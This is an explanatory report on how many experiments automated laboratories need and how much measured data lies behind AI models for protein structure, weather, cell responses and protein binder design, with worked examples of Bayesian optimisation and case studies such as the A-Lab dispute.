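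The accuracy a simulator needs also depends on whether mistakes can be corrected along the way. A walking robot can recover from a bad step, so its simulator can be fairly crude, while a chemist who has made the wrong molecule has to start again. In chaotic systems such as turbulent air, small errors grow so quickly that even a very good simulator can replace only short trials.

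## How many experiments does an automated laboratory need?

One automated laboratory improved a light-emitting material in 120 experiments, while another tested nearly 30,000 mixtures to make a protein more cheaply. The number of experiments needed depends on how many conditions the software can change, how noisy the measurements are, how good the final recipe has to be, and how well the software chooses what to try next. Calculations from physical laws can rule out many poor recipes beforehand, but they are often too inaccurate to identify the best one.

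### One cycle of Bayesian optimisation

Many automated laboratories choose their experiments by **Bayesian optimisation**. The software fits a statistical model to the results so far, uses it to score possible next experiments, runs the one with the highest score, and refits the model with the new result.

Suppose a chemist wants to find the temperature between 40 and 120 °C that gives the highest yield. Before any experiments, she expects a yield of about 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. She also expects similar temperatures to give similar yields. The model expresses this as a correlation ρ between the yields at two temperatures d degrees apart:

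ρ = exp(−d² / (2 × 20²))

The correlation is 0.88 for temperatures 10 °C apart and 0.14 for temperatures 40 °C apart. Statisticians call this kind of model a **Gaussian process**.

Her first run, at 80 °C, gives a yield of 70%. If that measurement is exact, the model predicts the following for any other temperature:

predicted yield = 50 + ρ × (70 − 50)

uncertainty = 20 × √(1 − ρ²)

Near 80 °C, the prediction is close to 70% and the uncertainty is small. Far from 80 °C, the prediction returns to 50% with an uncertainty of 20 points, because the one result provides little information about those temperatures.

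The software then calculates each temperature's **expected improvement**, the average amount by which it would beat the best result so far, counting zero when it falls short. If μ is the predicted yield, σ is the uncertainty and b is the best result so far, then

expected improvement = (μ − b) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), with z = (μ − b) / σ

Here φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(z) is the area under it to the left of z. A temperature can score well because its predicted yield is high or because its yield is very uncertain.

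| Temperature | Predicted yield | Uncertainty | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 °C | 69% | 5 points | 1.7 points |
| 100 °C | 62% | 16 points | 3.2 points |
| 120 °C | 53% | 20 points | 2.1 points |

The software chooses 100 °C, although the model predicts a higher yield at 85 °C. The software could equally have chosen 60 °C, which is just as far from 80 °C and has the same score. Suppose the run at 100 °C gives 76%. Yields now seem to rise with temperature, so the score for 60 °C falls to 0.7 and 120 °C now has the highest score. The cycle continues until the chemist runs out of money or no remaining experiment scores high enough to be worth running.

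Real laboratories usually vary several conditions at once, and one trial can involve many machines. *Self-Driving Laboratories for Development of New Functional Materials and Optimizing Known Reactions* describes a trial in Ada, a laboratory that makes thin films. Robots mix an ink, spread it over a spinning plate to form a film, heat and photograph the film, and measure how it absorbs light and conducts electricity. The software then uses the result to choose the next film to make.

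The method depends on assumptions about how gradually yields change with experimental conditions. If the best yields occur only within a range of 5 °C, a model in which yields change over 20 °C could easily miss them. The software normally estimates this distance from its results, but it has very few at the start. One remedy is to combine several models that use different distances. On two existing datasets, one such method needed 40% fewer trials than two standard ways of estimating a single distance.

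### Measuring how many experiments the software saves

The **acceleration factor** (AF) is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a target, divided by the number the tested method needs:

AF = n_reference / n_tested

The **enhancement factor** (EF) compares the best results that the two methods have found after the same number of experiments:

EF = best result of tested method / best result of reference method

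For example, if random choice takes 60 experiments to reach a yield of 80% and Bayesian optimisation takes 10, the acceleration factor is 6. If random choice has reached 64% after 10 experiments, the enhancement factor at that point is 80/64, or 1.25.

The maximum enhancement factor depends on the chemistry. Even a single random experiment gives, on average, about the median result, so the factor cannot exceed the best possible result divided by the median. If the best recipe yields 90% and the median recipe yields 50%, even perfect software could not achieve a factor above 1.8.

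Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed 42 studies containing 63 benchmarks. Acceleration factors ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6, and tended to rise with the number of variables. Enhancement factors peaked after about 10 to 20 experiments per variable, or 60 to 120 for a recipe with six variables. After the peak, random choice begins to catch up, because with enough experiments it finds good recipes too. The software's lead over random choice is largest at the peak, but the software may still be far from the best recipe.

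Adesiji and colleagues also ran simulations to find out what makes a search difficult. When good results lay in a narrower region, the number of experiments needed to reach the peak rose in proportion to how steeply the results changed. Adding noise sharply increased that number for the narrowest regions but had much less effect on the size of the software's lead.

### How long would random choice take?

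A simple calculation shows what a factor of 6 means in practice. If a laboratory chooses recipes at random, the chance that n experiments all miss the best 1% of recipes is 0.99^n. This falls to one half at

n = ln(0.5) / ln(0.99) = 69

A method with an acceleration factor of 6 would need about 12 experiments for the same 50% chance. For a 95% chance, random choice would need 299 experiments, the same number as in the test for 99% reliability, and the faster method would need about 50.

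These numbers don't depend on how many recipes are possible. Random choice is as likely to hit the best 1% of a trillion recipes as the best 1% of a thousand. A search becomes difficult when acceptable recipes are rare. If only one recipe in a million is good enough, random choice needs about 693,000 experiments for an even chance of finding one, and a sixfold reduction still leaves more than 115,000. Better software may have a larger advantage in such a search, but it has almost nothing to learn from until it tests something close to a good recipe.

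### Why acceleration factors are hard to compare

Adesiji and colleagues list 33 individual acceleration factors. They class only seven as experimental, meaning that researchers ran both of the methods being compared in the laboratory. Another 19 come from tests that replay old data. The software chooses from a table of recipes that someone has already measured, and looks up each result instead of running an experiment. This is cheap and repeatable, but the software can't choose a recipe that isn't in the table. The remaining seven come from calculations or simulations.

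The experimental group has a higher median, 18, so the replays do not seem to exaggerate the savings. But its seven factors come from only five teams. Teams whose software did no better than random choice may also have had little reason to publish the comparison. The reviewers found 111 studies of automated laboratories, and only about 40% of them reported any benchmark.

The reference method varies too. In 19 of the 33 cases it was random choice, and the median factor for those is 5. Other teams compared their software with an evenly spaced grid or another algorithm. One laboratory looking for a tough plastic structure tested a grid of 600 designs three times each. Its software matched the best design on the grid in about 100 experiments instead of 1,800, a factor of 18. Choosing a different target gave the same laboratory a factor of 56.

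Some reported speedup factors leave out experiments that the software needed. Smart Dope, a laboratory that makes light-emitting particles, first ran 150 experiments spread evenly over nine variables. The software trained on those results, then beat the best of them within four more experiments. The reported factor of 37.5 is evidently 150 divided by 4. Including the experiments it trained on, the software needed up to 154 to beat the best result from the first 150.

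Earlier knowledge can reduce the number of physical experiments a laboratory needs, if getting that knowledge doesn't require more of them. The team working on the plastic structures gave its software the results of computer simulations of how the structures deform. The software then needed a tenth as many physical experiments as the same method without the simulations.

Few studies compare the software with human experts, whom a laboratory would otherwise use. In one test where only temperature varied, experts took 13 or 14 trials to find the optimum and the software took 10. In another, 50 chemists and the software each tried to improve a reaction with ten variables, using results that robots had measured beforehand. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the software was ahead on average. Within 50 experiments it found the best recipe,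 which none of the chemists found.

The chemists probably did better at first because they already knew which ingredients tend to work together. A laboratory that can afford only five experiments might therefore do better with a good chemist than with Bayesian optimisation. (Some AI systems also begin with chemical knowledge, and a later section looks at how well they can predict results before any experiment.)

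### From 688 experiments to 120

In 2020, Burger and colleagues at the University of Liverpool described an early and widely known automated laboratory that used a mobile robot. The robot moved between ordinary laboratory instruments and ran 688 experiments in eight days. It searched over ten variables for mixtures that use light to produce hydrogen from water, and found some about six times as active as the initial ones. This sixfold improvement is not an acceleration factor, which would require a second search by another method.

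NC State's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours* describes a faster search from 2026. The laboratory, PoLARIS, makes lead-free, light-emitting crystals that are a few billionths of a metre thick and contain up to six elements. Each experiment takes place in a tiny droplet flowing through the equipment. The software varies conditions such as ingredient amounts, temperature and reaction time, and instruments measure the product's brightness.

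PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in 12 hours and found what NC State calls the best crystals in their class. If the 120 recipes had been chosen at random, there would have been a 70% chance of including at least one of the best 1%, regardless of the total number of possible recipes, which NC State emphasises was in the billions. The announcement is good evidence that 120 experiments were enough for this material, but weak evidence that the software made the difference, because it doesn't compare the software with random choice or with an expert.

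### Nearly 30,000 mixtures for one protein

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used a language model, GPT-5, instead of Bayesian optimisation to choose experiments. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe using it to try to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the contents of broken-up cells instead of in living ones. The target was a green fluorescent protein, so instruments could use its light to measure how much was made.

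GPT-5 designed plates with 78 different mixtures, each repeated four times. Software checked that the laboratory could carry out each design, robots ran it, and GPT-5 received the results and proposed the next batch. In six months they completed six rounds:

| Round | Mixtures tested | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,502 | GPT-5 had no earlier results |
| 1 | 1,656 | Results from round 0 |
| 2 | 3,586 | Extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
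| 3 | 3,211 | Internet access, a paper with the best published recipe, better DNA and cell extract |
| 4 | 4,244 | Results from round 3 |
| 5 | 7,809 | A new way of selecting designs |

The six rounds add up to 28,008 mixtures on 480 plates, although the paper gives a total of 29,527 mixtures. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates.

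The best mixture produced the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best published recipe, and yielded 27% more protein per litre. However, Ginkgo's staff improved the DNA and the cell extract just before round 3, when GPT-5 also gained access to the internet and the published recipe. Performance jumped in that round, but the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes. The figures for the published recipe also come from the laboratory that developed it, so differences in the extract may account for some of the improvement.

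According to the paper's figures, the mixture's cost per litre fell by about 23%, and roughly five-sixths of that reduction came from using less cell extract and DNA. The standard procedure fixed the amounts of both, so GPT-5 didn't choose them. Its main contribution was finding ingredients that kept the amount of protein high with less of these expensive materials.

No other method searched the same mixtures with the same equipment, so nobody can calculate an acceleration factor for GPT-5. The campaign shows that a language model can design workable experiments, since only two of the 480 plates turned out to have a fundamental design error after the robots had run them. It doesn't show that the problem needed 30,000 mixtures, or that GPT-5 chose them efficiently.

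Noise is one reason so many measurements were needed. At first, repeats of the same mixture on a plate often varied by more than 40% of their average. Staff changed several stock solutions so that the machines could dispense them more precisely, which reduced the typical variation to 17%. Because the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of repeats, four repeats at 17% variation give about the same precision as 22 repeats at 40%.

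### Testing hypotheses about yeast

A laboratory can also use experiments to test explanations. *Using a logical model to predict the growth of yeast* describes an earlier system that chose the experiment most likely to refute the largest number of its hypotheses. An optimiser would seldom choose an experiment with a poor predicted yield, but a system testing hypotheses might if the result would rule out several explanations.

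*Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system tested at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*, the software searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for logical patterns. It combined these with measurements of the chemicals inside yeast cells to produce 1,933 hypotheses about amino acids. A language model then helped design the experiments and translate them into instructions for the machines.

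The team selected hypotheses about five amino acids and tested how each amino acid affected yeast under chemical stress. Adding arginine to yeast treated with caffeine slowed growth more than expected from their separate effects. To detect such an interaction, a laboratory has to grow yeast under at least four conditions: with neither substance, with each alone and with both. Testing 1,933 such hypotheses could take up to 7,732 cultures before any repeats, although hypotheses can share some comparisons.

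Several predictions failed. Arginine did not protect yeast from lithium, and the evidence did not support the system's idea of how glutamate might protect it from formic acid. But chemical measurements from the glutamate experiment suggested that aminoadipate might protect yeast instead. When the laboratory added aminoadipate to yeast exposed to formic acid, growth improved by about 7% for each additional millimole per litre. An optimiser that recorded only growth would not have had the chemical measurements that suggested trying aminoadipate.

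The system also avoided an experiment by searching its own records. It had proposed that proline would help yeast resist formic acid, but an earlier experiment had included proline as a control, and those results contradicted the idea. People still chose the general topic, moved plates between machines and replaced supplies. The system had tested only fairly simple interactions.

### The dispute over the A-Lab

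More experiments don't help if the laboratory misidentifies what it has made. The best-known dispute about this concerns the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which mixes powders, heats them and analyses the products. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, a 2023 paper in *Nature* reported that the lab had autonomously made dozens of new materials within days.

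*Sustainable Materials Design With Multi‐Modal Artificial Intelligence* describes how the laboratory worked. Calculations predicted which compounds should be stable, and software used patterns learned from published papers to propose recipes. After each attempt, a machine-learning model identified the product from its X-ray diffraction pattern, and other software checked the identification. The laboratory used the results to help plan further attempts.

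X-ray diffraction works because layers of atoms in a crystal reflect X-rays strongly only at certain angles:

nλ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength of the X-rays, d is the distance between layers, θ is the angle and n is a whole number. Each crystal structure produces its own pattern of peaks. To check an identification, the software calculates the pattern that a proposed structure would produce, then adjusts details such as the distances between atoms until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. This is called **Rietveld refinement**. A close match supports the proposed structure, but another structure may match just as well.

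Leeman and colleagues, who were outside researchers, questioned whether automated refinement could reliably identify the A-Lab's products. They also argued that the analysis had neglected disorder, as *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports. In a disordered crystal, two elements can share the same positions at random instead of each having its own. The ordered and disordered versions can have almost the same distances between layers, so their main diffraction peaks appear at nearly the same angles and only some weaker peaks differ. Software that considers only ordered structures can therefore mistake a known, disordered material for a new, ordered one.

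*Nature* published a correction in 2026 that upheld 36 of the 40 reported successes and classed the other four as inconclusive. The A-Lab's corrected result is 36 compounds made out of 57 targets in 17 days, or 63%. The correction also narrowed the claim of novelty to materials that were new to the laboratory's prediction platform, so other chemists might already have made some of them.

The correction supports most of the A-Lab team's identifications, but it also supports the critics on novelty. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) lists the correction as an author correction, so the count of 36 is not an independent assessment. Cheetham and Seshadri's separate criticism concerns the crystals predicted by GNoME, an AI system, not the materials the A-Lab made.

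Running more samples would not have settled the dispute. Repeats reduce random error, but if the software is biased toward ordered structures, it will make the same mistake however many samples it analyzes. The laboratory's identifications also determine which experiments it runs next, so it may stop working on a target wrongly recorded as a success. A better approach is to compare several possible identifications for each pattern, which the software in *Dara* (2025) automates, and to have people check important cases with other methods.

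### Finding one good recipe or predicting them all

Finding a good recipe usually takes far fewer experiments than learning to predict the result of every recipe. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a review, describes a system that optimised an enzyme test after trying 7% of the possible combinations. An optimiser can stop testing low temperatures once a few results show that they work badly, but a predictor also has to get the yields at those temperatures right, such as whether a particular one gives 12% or 17%.

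If the chemist's assumptions about smoothness are correct, five experiments, one every 20 °C, are enough to predict the yield at the temperatures in between to within about 3.5 points. A full grid for six variables at five levels each would take 5⁶, or 15,625, experiments, while 10 to 20 experiments per variable would total 60 to 120.

A full grid is the worst case. If the six variables act independently, the chemist can start from one recipe and change one variable at a time, which takes 1 + 6 × 4 = 25 experiments. If the variables interact only in pairs and the yield follows a quadratic formula, the formula has 28 coefficients, so she needs at least 28 experiments. Predicting the whole range could therefore take a few dozen experiments or many thousands, depending on how simple the chemistry is, and she would need other evidence or more experiments to find that out.

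The two goals also call for different experiments. After the first run at 80 °C, the software chose 100 °C because that temperature had the highest expected improvement. To predict yields across the whole range, it could instead have chosen the temperature where the predicted yield was most uncertain, which was at one end of the range. An optimiser's results tend to cluster around good recipes, so a model fitted to them can be accurate near those recipes and poor elsewhere.

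A laboratory can confirm that one recipe is good by repeating it several times, but to check predictions across the whole range, it must test many additional recipes chosen at random, such as the 59 cases in the earlier calculation for prediction intervals.

An optimised recipe may also stop being the best when conditions change. Smith and colleagues compared six leading mixtures, and the one that made protein most cheaply in 2-millilitre tubes produced the least protein in the small wells used for screening, probably because tubes let in more oxygen. The team also tried another of the six mixtures on twelve other proteins, and it made only six of them in amounts large enough to see in a standard test. After nearly 30,000 mixtures, the laboratory had a cheaper way to make one protein, but it still needed new experiments to find out which other proteins the recipe could make.

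## How many measurements lie behind the best scientific prediction models?

AlphaFold2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, can often predict the shape of a protein that no laboratory has examined. It was trained on about 132,000 measured protein structures, which took scientists decades to collect and would cost about $13 billion to measure again. AI weather models were also trained on decades of measurements, and the best now beat conventional forecasts. Models of how cells respond to genetic changes have been trained on far fewer interventions, and in a well-known comparison they did worse than simple addition.

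### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Laboratories determine these shapes with X-ray diffraction and other methods, then deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank (PDB). The PDB reached 10,000 structures by 1999 and 100,000 by 2014, and *Protein Data Bank PDB fifty three years young* puts the current total at more than 230,000. RCSB PDB's *Impact*, a page from the archive's American branch, estimates that replacing them all would cost over $20 billion, assuming $100,000 per structure. At that price, the structures used to train AlphaFold2 would cost about $13 billion to replace, though its developers could download them for free.

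AlphaFold2 also uses protein sequences, which are much cheaper to measure than structures. For each protein, software collects the sequences of related proteins from other organisms and lines them up. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that tend to change together are probably close together. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) attribute AlphaFold2's success on proteins that resemble no known structure to this information, which is drawn from billions of sequences. AlphaFold2 does less well on proteins with no known relatives.

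A common measure of accuracy, lDDT, compares predicted and measured distances between amino acids that are near each other in the real protein. The score is the share of predicted distances that fall within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms of the measured ones, averaged over the four cutoffs. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of a small atom.) OpenFold, an open-source copy of AlphaFold2, scores about 0.91 out of 1 on roughly 180 protein chains from late 2021.

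*OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of the archive the system needs by training copies of the system on random samples. In short training runs, a copy with 10,000 chains scored over 0.81, while one with all the data peaked at 0.83. A copy with only 1,000 chains scored 0.64, slightly above the first AlphaFold's median score in an earlier contest, although the first AlphaFold had trained on more than 100,000 chains. Better software had evidently cut the data needed for that modest accuracy by a factor of about 100.

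These results don't show that 10,000 structures would have been enough to create AlphaFold2. The copies did not learn the rarer structural elements in the short runs. DeepMind had also developed the design with the full archive available, and a team with a tenth of the data might not have found it.

Proteins that can take more than one shape are harder to predict. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* describes a version of AlphaFold2 that Bryant and Noé retrained without any alternative shapes. It correctly predicted 57% of the withheld shapes, mostly those that differed by small or moderate movements, but failed systematically on proteins that switch between very different folds.

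### Small molecules bound to proteins

Most drugs are small molecules that fit into a pocket on a protein, so chemists need to know where in the pocket a molecule will sit. Newer systems such as AlphaFold3, Chai-1 and Boltz-2 predict the structure of the protein and the bound molecule, or **ligand**, together.

Škrinjar and colleagues tested four of these systems on 2,600 protein–ligand structures published after the systems' training data ended. A prediction counted as correct if the ligand's atoms were typically within 2 ångströms of their true positions and its contacts with the protein were also accurate. The success rate fell as the pocket and the ligand's position in it became less like anything in the training data. Boltz-2 was trained on over 25,000 more PDB entries than its predecessor, but the extra data did not noticeably help with unfamiliar cases.

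For familiar cases, the researchers came close to AlphaFold3's accuracy by copying the ligand's position from the most similar training structure, at least when they judged position alone. This is good evidence that much of the systems' success comes from memorizing training structures.

It is less clear whether unfamiliar cases are also harder in themselves. Škrinjar and colleagues ran conventional docking software, which uses approximate physics to fit a ligand into a given protein shape. Given the correct shape, it did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar cases. But in *MIRAGE* (2026), a docking program succeeded on 86% of proteins similar to the training data and 62% of those from new families, so some of the gap may come from the proteins themselves.

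Average scores can hide poor performance on ligands unlike those in the training data. *Pearl* (2025) reports that its own model succeeded on 85.2% of Škrinjar and colleagues' benchmark, compared with 74.4% for AlphaFold3. But about three-quarters of the ligands in that benchmark are fairly similar to a training example, so a model that got only those right would score about 75%.

A later test had more encouraging results. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions with unpublished structures of 489 ligands bound to Mac1, part of a coronavirus protein. AlphaFold3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the ligands correctly, Boltz-2 53%, and a docking program 40%. Accuracy did not depend noticeably on a ligand's chemical similarity to those in the training data.

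The protein itself was not new to the systems, however, because public databases contained up to 326 of the team's earlier Mac1 ligands before the systems' training data ended. A chemically new ligand can also bind in much the same position as an old one, which probably explains why the two studies seem to disagree. AlphaFold3 did badly when a ligand forced the protein into an unusual shape, correctly predicting 4 of 19 cases in which the protein's backbone twisted and none of 20 in which a loop opened.

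### Weather forecasts

Machine-learned weather models train on **reanalysis**, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. The usual dataset, ERA5, uses observations from satellites, weather balloons and ground stations. A model trained on the years 1979 to 2018 can learn from about 29,000 twice-daily snapshots of the whole atmosphere, each covering about a million grid points at full resolution. Weather services gathered the observations over those decades for their own forecasts, and no one can go back and repeat them.

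The trained model takes in the current state of the atmosphere and predicts the state some hours later, then uses that prediction as the input for the next step. Most such models still depend on conventional physics for both the starting state and the reanalysis.

The atmosphere is chaotic, so forecasters usually issue an ensemble of many possible outcomes. They often score it with the continuous ranked probability score:

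CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − H(z)]² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at or below z, and H(z) is 0 if z is below the observed temperature and 1 otherwise. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecast gives equal chances to 38 °C and 42 °C, and the temperature is 42 °C. Between those temperatures, F is 0.5 and H is 0, so the score is 0.5² × 4 = 1. A single forecast of 40 °C would score 2, which is its error in degrees.

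*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), using land temperatures in 2022. On three-day forecasts, Google's WeatherNext 2 scored 25% better than the ECMWF ensemble and GenCast scored 17% better. Conventional statistical corrections improved the ECMWF ensemble's score by 14%, so comparing the AI models with uncorrected forecasts overstates their practical advantage.

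### Heat that nobody has recorded before

Record-breaking weather tests whether these models can predict conditions outside their data. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues (not the team that tested robot policies on LIBERO-MAX) found that three AI models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much. The errors grew as events exceeded the old records by more, and the researchers concluded that AI weather models have a structural problem with unprecedented conditions.

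Wessel and colleagues dispute that conclusion, as do Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues in *Beyond the record* (2026). The models in the earlier test produced single forecasts and had learned to predict the average outcome. If tomorrow has a 20% chance of reaching 42 °C and an 80% chance of reaching 37 °C, the average is 38 °C. A model that predicts this average will not forecast a new record where the existing one is 40 °C, even if it has the probabilities exactly right.

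Ensembles avoid this problem and perform much better. In Wessel and colleagues' test, 39% to 45% of the heat records that occurred were hotter than every member of the ECMWF ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made. For WeatherNext 2, the figure was 9% to 17%. The AI ensembles were also well calibrated, whereas records occurred about 1.5 times as often as the ECMWF ensemble predicted. Statistical correction lowered the ECMWF ensemble's figure to 9% to 16%, but the corrected ensemble predicted records too often.

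Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind, scoring only the part of each forecast beyond the local record. All four beat the ECMWF ensemble on heat records, by 18% to 34% two days ahead but by only 2% to 10% at ten days. Results for wind were less consistent. One small model was 29% worse than the ECMWF ensemble at two days, and two others lost their advantage for more extreme winds at longer range.

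The AI advantage seemed to grow for heat far beyond the record, but the evidence is limited. The researchers measured how far each case exceeded the local record for its calendar month, using the year-to-year standard deviation of that month's maximum as the unit. Only 28 cases exceeded the record by more than two standard deviations, and several may belong to the same heatwave. The ECMWF ensemble forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, so the AI models gained mostly by raising fewer false alarms. In the 28 cases where such heat did occur, WeatherNext 2 scored 18% worse than the ECMWF ensemble.

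The results also depend on the reference data. When Van Velthoven and colleagues judged ordinary temperature forecasts against ECMWF's own analyses instead of ERA5, three of the four AI models were 43% to 61% worse than the ECMWF ensemble at two days. WeatherNext 2, whose developers had fine-tuned it on those analyses, was still 31% better. Wessel and colleagues also checked their results against weather station measurements, which supported the advantage on heat. Both studies cover only one year, so they can't show how well the models would perform in a much warmer climate.

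### How cells respond to genetic changes

Biologists want to predict what happens inside a cell when they switch a gene on or off. A typical experiment changes one or two genes and measures the activity of thousands of others. Several groups have built **foundation models**, pretrained on measurements of millions of cells, partly in the hope of replacing such experiments.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other deep-learning models. In one dataset, researchers had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs in leukaemia cells. The models trained on all 100 single changes and half the pairs, then predicted the results for the other half. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues compared them with a formula that adds the two single effects:

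y_AB = y_A + y_B − y_0

Here y_0 is a gene's activity in unaltered cells, on a logarithmic scale, and y_A and y_B are its activity after change A alone and change B alone. For example, if a gene's activity is normally 5, and rises to 6 with A alone and to 7 with B alone, the formula predicts 6 + 7 − 5 = 8 with both.

All seven models had substantially larger errors than this formula, which uses none of the data on pairs. One reason is that clear departures from addition were rare. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 among a possible 124,000, or about 4%. The models also found these departures no better than a rule that always predicts no change from unaltered cells.

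The models also did not consistently outperform simple methods, even one that predicted the average response for every gene, when predicting the effects of changing a single gene not changed in the training data. The best method was a linear model trained on the same kind of experiment in another cell line. Pretraining on large collections of unaltered cells helped only slightly, which suggests that the models were limited more by a shortage of data from interventions than by a shortage of observational data.

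Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), of the drug company Pfizer, also found that a simple method beat the best deep-learning models, in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*. *Systema* found that averages did about as well as three established models on ten datasets. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* extends the finding to a different task, predicting how an untested group of cells will respond to a known stimulus.

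The main reply concerns how to score the models. An average error over many genes rewards cautious predictions, while a biologist may care about the few genes that respond most. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* says that foundation models do better on certain measures in some newer benchmarks, and that "the jury is still out". Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had tried several measures, including ones restricted to the genes that responded most, and the overall result did not change. They had also asked the models' developers to check their code. Their study covers only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, so it is stronger evidence about the models of 2025 than about what is possible with better data.

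Newer datasets are much larger in some respects. Tahoe-100M, released in 2025, contains about 100 million cells from 50 cancer cell lines, but covers only about 1,100 drug treatments. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, based its 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge on 300 genetic changes in one line of stem cells. If too few interventions have been tested, the number of treatments and genetic changes matters more than the number of cells.

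### Designing proteins that bind a target

Biologists also design new proteins that attach to a chosen target, for example to block a virus or help immune cells recognise a cancer. Earlier methods generally had success rates below 1%, or even below 0.01%, depending on the target, according to *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association*. In *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* (2023), researchers generated about 2 million designs per target on a computer and tested about 20,000 of them in yeast. They chose a quarter of the tested designs by keeping only those that AlphaFold2 confidently predicted would bind.

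Later systems build the prediction into the design process. BindCraft starts with a random amino acid sequence and uses AlphaFold2 to predict how it would fit the target. It then works backwards through the network to find which changes to the sequence would raise AlphaFold2's confidence, makes them, and repeats. According to *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design*, other software then redesigns the parts of the protein that don't touch the target, and final filters remove weak candidates.

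BindCraft's developers report success rates of 10% to 100%, depending on the target, according to *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*. In a contest described in *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs*, teams from 42 countries submitted 12,000 designs against CD20, a protein found on some cancer cells. The organisers put the designs on immune cells and looked for those that made the cells multiply in response to CD20. They found 707 successes, or 5.9%. The teams' success rates ranged from 0.6% to 38.4%.

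If each design succeeds independently with probability s, the number of tests for a 95% chance of at least one success is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − s), the same calculation as for a run without failures:

| Success rate per design | Designs to test |
|---|---|
| 0.01% (earlier methods, hard target) | 29,956 |
| 1% (earlier methods, easier target) | 299 |
| 0.6% (lowest team in the contest) | 498 |
| 5.9% (contest average) | 50 |
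| 10% (lowest rate reported for BindCraft) | 29 |
| 38.4% (highest team in the contest) | 7 |

The number of tests has therefore fallen in many cases from hundreds or tens of thousands to dozens. The definitions of success differ, though, because the contest required a response from living cells, which is harder to achieve than binding alone. Designs for one target also tend to fail together, so a difficult target can need many more tests than the formula gives.

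Computing replaced many of the laboratory tests. For a protein found on multiple myeloma cells, *Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimeric antigen receptors* reports generating 20,000 to 30,000 structures with RFdiffusion and 1,000 to 2,000 designs with BindCraft. The software can help select among these candidates only because it has learned from the PDB. BindCraft uses AlphaFold2's predictions, and *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* describes fine-tuning RFdiffusion on structures of protein complexes. A laboratory that now needs 30 tests also relies on more than 100,000 earlier measurements.

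### Why some fields are easier to predict

| Field | Measurements the models learned from | Time and cost | Accuracy | Where predictions fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | About 132,000 structures, plus billions of sequences | Decades, about $13 billion for the structures | lDDT of about 0.91 | Proteins that switch folds or have no known relatives, unfamiliar ligand positions |
| Weather | About 40 years of global reanalysis | Decades of routine observation, impossible to repeat | 17% to 25% better than the ECMWF ensemble for temperature at three days | Some extreme winds, smaller advantage at longer range |
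| Cell responses | 100 single changes and 62 pairs in the main test, plus millions of unaltered cells | Individual laboratory screens | Worse than adding the single effects | Interactions between genes, genes nobody has changed |
| Protein binders | The protein structures above, plus tests for each target | Dozens of new tests for many targets | 0.6% to 38.4% of designs per team in the CD20 contest | Difficult targets, binding that doesn't produce the desired effect |

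A dataset is more useful if it covers the whole problem evenly. Ahdritz and colleagues removed entire families of protein shapes from the training data and found that a copy of AlphaFold2 trained on about 6,400 chains from a tenth of the families was less accurate than one trained on 5,000 chains chosen at random. The gene experiments cover far less of their problem. The leukaemia dataset measures 19,264 genes, which could form about 186 million pairs, but it covers only 124 of those pairs, in one type of cell.

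Measurement noise adds to the problem. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* describes a standard screen with 1,092 genetic changes and over 170,000 cells, or about 156 cells per change. Averaging over that many cells reduces random variation by a factor of about 12, but it doesn't help if the genetic change failed to take effect, and Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues did not remove such cases. Protein structures are usually much more precise, but ligands can be hard to see even in good data. Kim and colleagues excluded 68 of their 551 structures because part of the ligand was too faint.

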